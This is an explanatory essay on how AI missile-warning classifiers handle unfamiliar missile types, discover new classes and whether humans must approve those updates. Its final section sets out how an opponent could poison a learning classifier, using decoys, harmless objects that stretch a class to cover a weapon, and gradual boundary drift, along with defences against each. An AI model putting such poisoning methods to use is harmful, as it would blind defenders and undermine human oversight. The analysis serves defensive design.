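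It isn't clear whether an unfamiliar launch should worry the crew more than a familiar one, because with no attacks on record, nobody can estimate from data how often an attacker would use an unfamiliar missile. Suppose 1% of peaceful launches look unfamiliar. If an attacker would use an unfamiliar missile 10% of the time, seeing one multiplies the odds of an attack by ten. But an attacker might prefer missiles it has tested for decades. If it would use an unfamiliar one only 0.5% of the time, seeing one halves the odds.

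Judging danger takes other evidence. Agahi (2026) points out in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI may detect launches well but lack the political and military context needed to tell whether a launch is a threat. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, used that kind of context in September 1983, when a satellite warning system reported several missiles launched from the United States. He judged the alarm false because the satellite's visual picture didn't confirm it, a surprise attack seemed unlikely, and a real one would have involved more than a few missiles. He also knew the system was new and had given false alarms before.

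An investigation reportedly found that the 1983 alarm occurred because the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting. No new missile type was involved. This is the same kind of error as rejecting a truck on frozen ground, except that the system mistook the strange signal for a known threat.

A warning display should therefore show separately which known class an object most resembles, how unfamiliar it is, where it is heading and how many others are in flight. The Soviet system already graded alarms by the number of targets, with levels such as "a single target" and "a massive launch". Combining all this into a single threat score would hide the facts that resolved both alarms.

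### A new missile tested every month

Discovery is more useful when a new type of threat appears repeatedly before anyone uses it in an attack. Suppose a country tests a new missile once a month for a year, and a neighbour's warning network records those 12 flights along with 388 launches of known types. At the rates assumed for the sensor network, the warning network rejects about ten of the test flights and 19 of the known launches. About a third of the rejected events belong to the new class, compared with 0.16% in the sensor network.

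An expert can examine 29 events without clustering, but grouping can still help by showing that a rejected flight in June matches others from February and March. If the method needs five examples to form a group, the candidate class appears after about six months on average (5 / 0.8 = 6.25 tests).

The wait gets much longer if the new missile resembles an old one. Suppose the system rejects only 35% of the new missile's flights, which is the detection rate of a strong network on the hardest recent photograph test. The fifth rejection would then take 14 months on average, and the chance of getting five from the 12 tests would be only 42%. Even these figures assume that the system decides independently about each flight. Flights of one type tend to look alike, so the system may well accept nearly all of them.

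Test flights also share features that an attack would not. They may all start from one test range and end in the same stretch of ocean, so a network could learn to recognise the range instead of the missile. An attack from another site would then look unknown again. Operators can reduce this risk by leaving the launch position out of the data used to identify the missile. They also have to watch for the opposite error, in which the system splits steep and shallow flights of one missile into two new types.

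The most serious problem is that every flight in the candidate class was harmless, so a system that learned danger from outcomes would label the missile harmless just as it became ready for use. Twelve flights without an attack are too few to support that label, since they are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a chance of attack as high as 22% on each flight. That calculation also treats the flights as random draws, although the missile's owner decides when the testing ends and the attack begins. A better label would be "new missile type, seen only in tests", with the danger of each later flight judged by its trajectory and context.

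Discovery therefore gives people several months to learn what the missile can do and lets the system identify it immediately in an attack.

### Comparing four designs

The table compares four ways to handle a new missile type. The five examples are the minimum group size assumed above:

| Design | Response to the first flight | Examples needed to name the type | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection only | "Unknown" within seconds | Never names it | Repeats the same alarm for every flight |
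| Rejection, then discovery with human confirmation | "Unknown" within seconds | About five, plus a person's review | Names the type too late, or only its most unusual flights |
| Automatic discovery that changes alarms by itself | "Unknown" within seconds | About five | Silences or multiplies alarms before anyone notices |
| Classes built in advance | A name within seconds, if the forecast was right | None, or one | Matches the wrong description with confidence |

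The first three designs all miss a new missile that the classifier labels as a known type with high confidence. They differ in what happens after a correct rejection. With rejection only, staff would have to investigate the new missile's tenth test flight as if it were the first, and they might start to dismiss such alarms.

Only a system that builds classes in advance could have identified the Norwegian rocket on its first flight. Norway had sent a letter on 21 December 1994 announcing the launch of a four-stage Black Brant XII and two small weather rockets. The letter listed the launcher's coordinates, a launch period from 15 January to 10 February, a daily window from 05:00 to 12:00 local time, and an impact area for every stage. The last stage was to land in an ellipse about 600 km long, centred roughly 1,800 km north of the launch site.

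Software could have used that letter to define a temporary class. The rocket launched at 07:24 Norwegian time, within the announced window, and minutes later the software could have compared its direction and computed landing point with the announcement. Podvig thinks the radar operators most likely never received the letter. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project also considers it possible that someone registered the letter without noticing how big the rocket would be. In either case, communication failed, and a better rejection score would not have fixed that.

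Agahi describes comparing the infrared signature of a suspected hostile missile launch with the signatures of known missiles. If nobody has recorded a new missile's signature, engineers have to simulate it from intelligence about the missile's size and engine. The simulated signature may differ from the real one in ways that matter to a classifier, as G-OpenMax's artificial drone signals differed from real ones.

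One labelled recording is better evidence than a simulation, but it doesn't show how much the class varies. Suppose the system reduces each flight to a single number, and the first test gives 12. Later flights might fall between 11 and 13 or between 8 and 16, and the system has to set a boundary before there is data to show which range is right. A simulation can help estimate the range, because engineers can vary the payload and trajectory and see how much the number changes.

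The 1978 incident shows why simulated flights must stay apart from live data. In a similar case in March 1979, the Soviet system processed a US missile trajectory kept for calibration as if it were real.

For missile warning, the best choice is to combine prepared classes with rejection of unknown inputs and human-confirmed discovery of new classes. There is no time to learn during a flight, so the system can only assign an input to a prepared class or reject it. Discovery takes place between flights and adds new classes to the prepared set.

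### What officials and contractors have announced

In September 2025 the US Space Force accepted new processing software for its infrared warning satellites, part of a programme called FORGE. Space Systems Command, which buys the force's equipment, announced better sensor processing, longer tracking and faster threat detection, but did not mention machine learning. The contractor, SciTec (2025), stated that the software uses "AI/ML throughout the stack" to detect stealthier threats sooner, and that the company can now deliver improvements to the working system continuously.

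Regular software updates from engineers do not mean that a system can change its own alarms, and neither announcement describes software that forms new threat classes. FORGE's use for technical intelligence as well as missile warning would help discovery, because the same recordings can reach both the crew that needs an immediate answer and the analysts who could confirm a new missile type.

Space Systems Command's *The Guardian's Edge*, from early 2026, gives the example of a specialised AI application that could help a warning unit instantly determine what type of missile it is tracking. To handle a new missile, such a tool would need to be able to answer "unknown".

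In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that looks for commercial technology, sought AI that can cut through the confusion of missile defence (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*). Its notice, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, states that existing tools struggle to track emerging threats and keep threat models current. The unit wants software that continuously updates its models of weapons' performance and shows new data within five seconds. The alerts must work with an analyst in the loop, with a person supervising, or in automated workflows. These options leave open whether an update may change the alerts before anyone has approved it.

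Contractors are also interested in continuous learning. Lockheed Martin's *From Earth to Orbit* describes it as a future aim for an interceptor, which would use flight and sensor data to refine its guidance. An error in that guidance could make the interceptor miss, while an error in a warning system could keep anyone from launching one.

GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that Admiral Correll, the commander of US Strategic Command, has said AI can flag signs of change long before a human analyst but will not replace humans for key decisions. Approving a new class is one of those key decisions if it determines which launches will raise an alarm next year, even though it may look like routine data work.

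### Automatic updating or human confirmation

The arguments for automatic updating are its speed and the shortage of analysts. Agahi notes that people may struggle to process the growing volume of satellite and radar data quickly enough in a crisis. If 50 unfamiliar drones crossed a border in an hour, software that immediately grouped them could spare staff from investigating 50 separate alarms.

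That benefit comes from grouping, which doesn't require the system to change its own alarms. For missiles, automatic changes would also save little time. In the monthly tests, the candidate class takes about six months to form, so a one-week review adds only 4% to the wait. In a case like the Norwegian rocket, there is nothing to update until the flight is over. The case for automatic changes is stronger for network attacks, where thousands of similar events can arrive within minutes and most individual errors do less harm.

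Wrongly marking a class as harmless is also harder to catch than wrongly marking it as dangerous, because later flights raise no alarm and nobody has a reason to look. When the system wrongly marks a class as dangerous, the next harmless flight sets off an alarm, and the investigation reveals the mistake. If a rule automatically cleared any class after ten flights without damage, the missile in the monthly tests could stop raising alarms before its last two tests, and the next flight after those might be an attack.

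A sensible rule would let software group events and flag them for an analyst, but require a person to approve any change that silences an alarm. New high-level alarms should also need approval, because false alarms can be harmful. The analyst must be able to answer "not enough evidence", which would leave the class unconfirmed and the alarms unchanged.

Keating (2026) argues in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that the pitfalls of AI-enabled weapons remain even with a human in the loop. He says people who trust human oversight presumably imagine someone like Petrov, who in the familiar story chose not to alert his superiors. In Podvig's account, however, the alarm appears to have gone up the chain of command automatically, Petrov reported that he thought it was false, and others would probably have reached the same conclusion without him.

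Petrov's judgement was useful because he had evidence that the algorithm had not used. An analyst who sees only a plot of the embeddings and a confidence score has no such evidence and will tend to approve whatever the software proposes. To confirm a missile class, the analyst needs the original recordings and some independent source, such as photographs of the launch site.

### Decoys that teach the wrong lesson

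Attackers usually use decoys during an attack, to make a defender track or shoot at the wrong objects. In February 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for sensors that can tell decoys from real missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors*. An opponent can also use decoys months before an attack to influence which classes a system forms, if that system learns from what it observes.

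The simplest way for an opponent to attack the system is to overload its analysts. If analysts can check 20 alarms a day and already receive that many, an opponent who adds 20 strange but harmless balloons forces them to either leave half the alarms unchecked or raise the alarm threshold and miss more real threats.

A more patient opponent could get the system to learn a harmless class that would also include a future weapon. Suppose each object is again a single number, the weapon will register at 12, and the system rejects anything above 8. The opponent releases harmless objects at 10, 11 and 12. Analysts examine them, find them harmless and approve a class centred on 11 that accepts everything from 8 to 14. The weapon will then raise no alarm. Human confirmation doesn't prevent this, because the analysts are right that the objects form a group and are harmless. They go wrong in assuming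 that anything similar is harmless too.

Classes that update themselves after every event are open to a slower attack. Suppose a harmless class has 20 members, a mean of 5 and a radius of 3, so it accepts objects up to 8. If an opponent keeps sending objects just inside the upper edge, each one raises the mean and the edge slightly, and after about 60 objects the class accepts one at 12. If the class started with 5,000 members, the same shift would take about 14,000 objects, so new and rare classes are much easier to manipulate than old ones. Operators can block this attack by fixing each boundary until a person reviews it, and by comparing every update with the original class instead of the previous update.

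An opponent can also try to prevent a class from forming by changing the payload or trajectory on every test so that the flights don't group together. These changes make the missile harder to test properly, and analysts may still link the flights through the launch site or intelligence from other sources.

If operators discover the deception later, they need to know which events shaped which class. The Defense Innovation Unit has asked that software record where its data came from and that suppliers document their training data. These records would let operators remove the misleading events and rebuild the class.

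Operators could also keep an older copy of the classifier running and have a person check any event that the old copy rejects and the new one accepts. In the example with the harmless objects, the old copy would still reject the weapon at 12, but it would also reject every legitimate new class, bringing back many of the alarms that learning was supposed to remove. A missile-warning network could limit the extra work by checking only objects whose trajectory could threaten the territory it protects, including those that might explode high above it.
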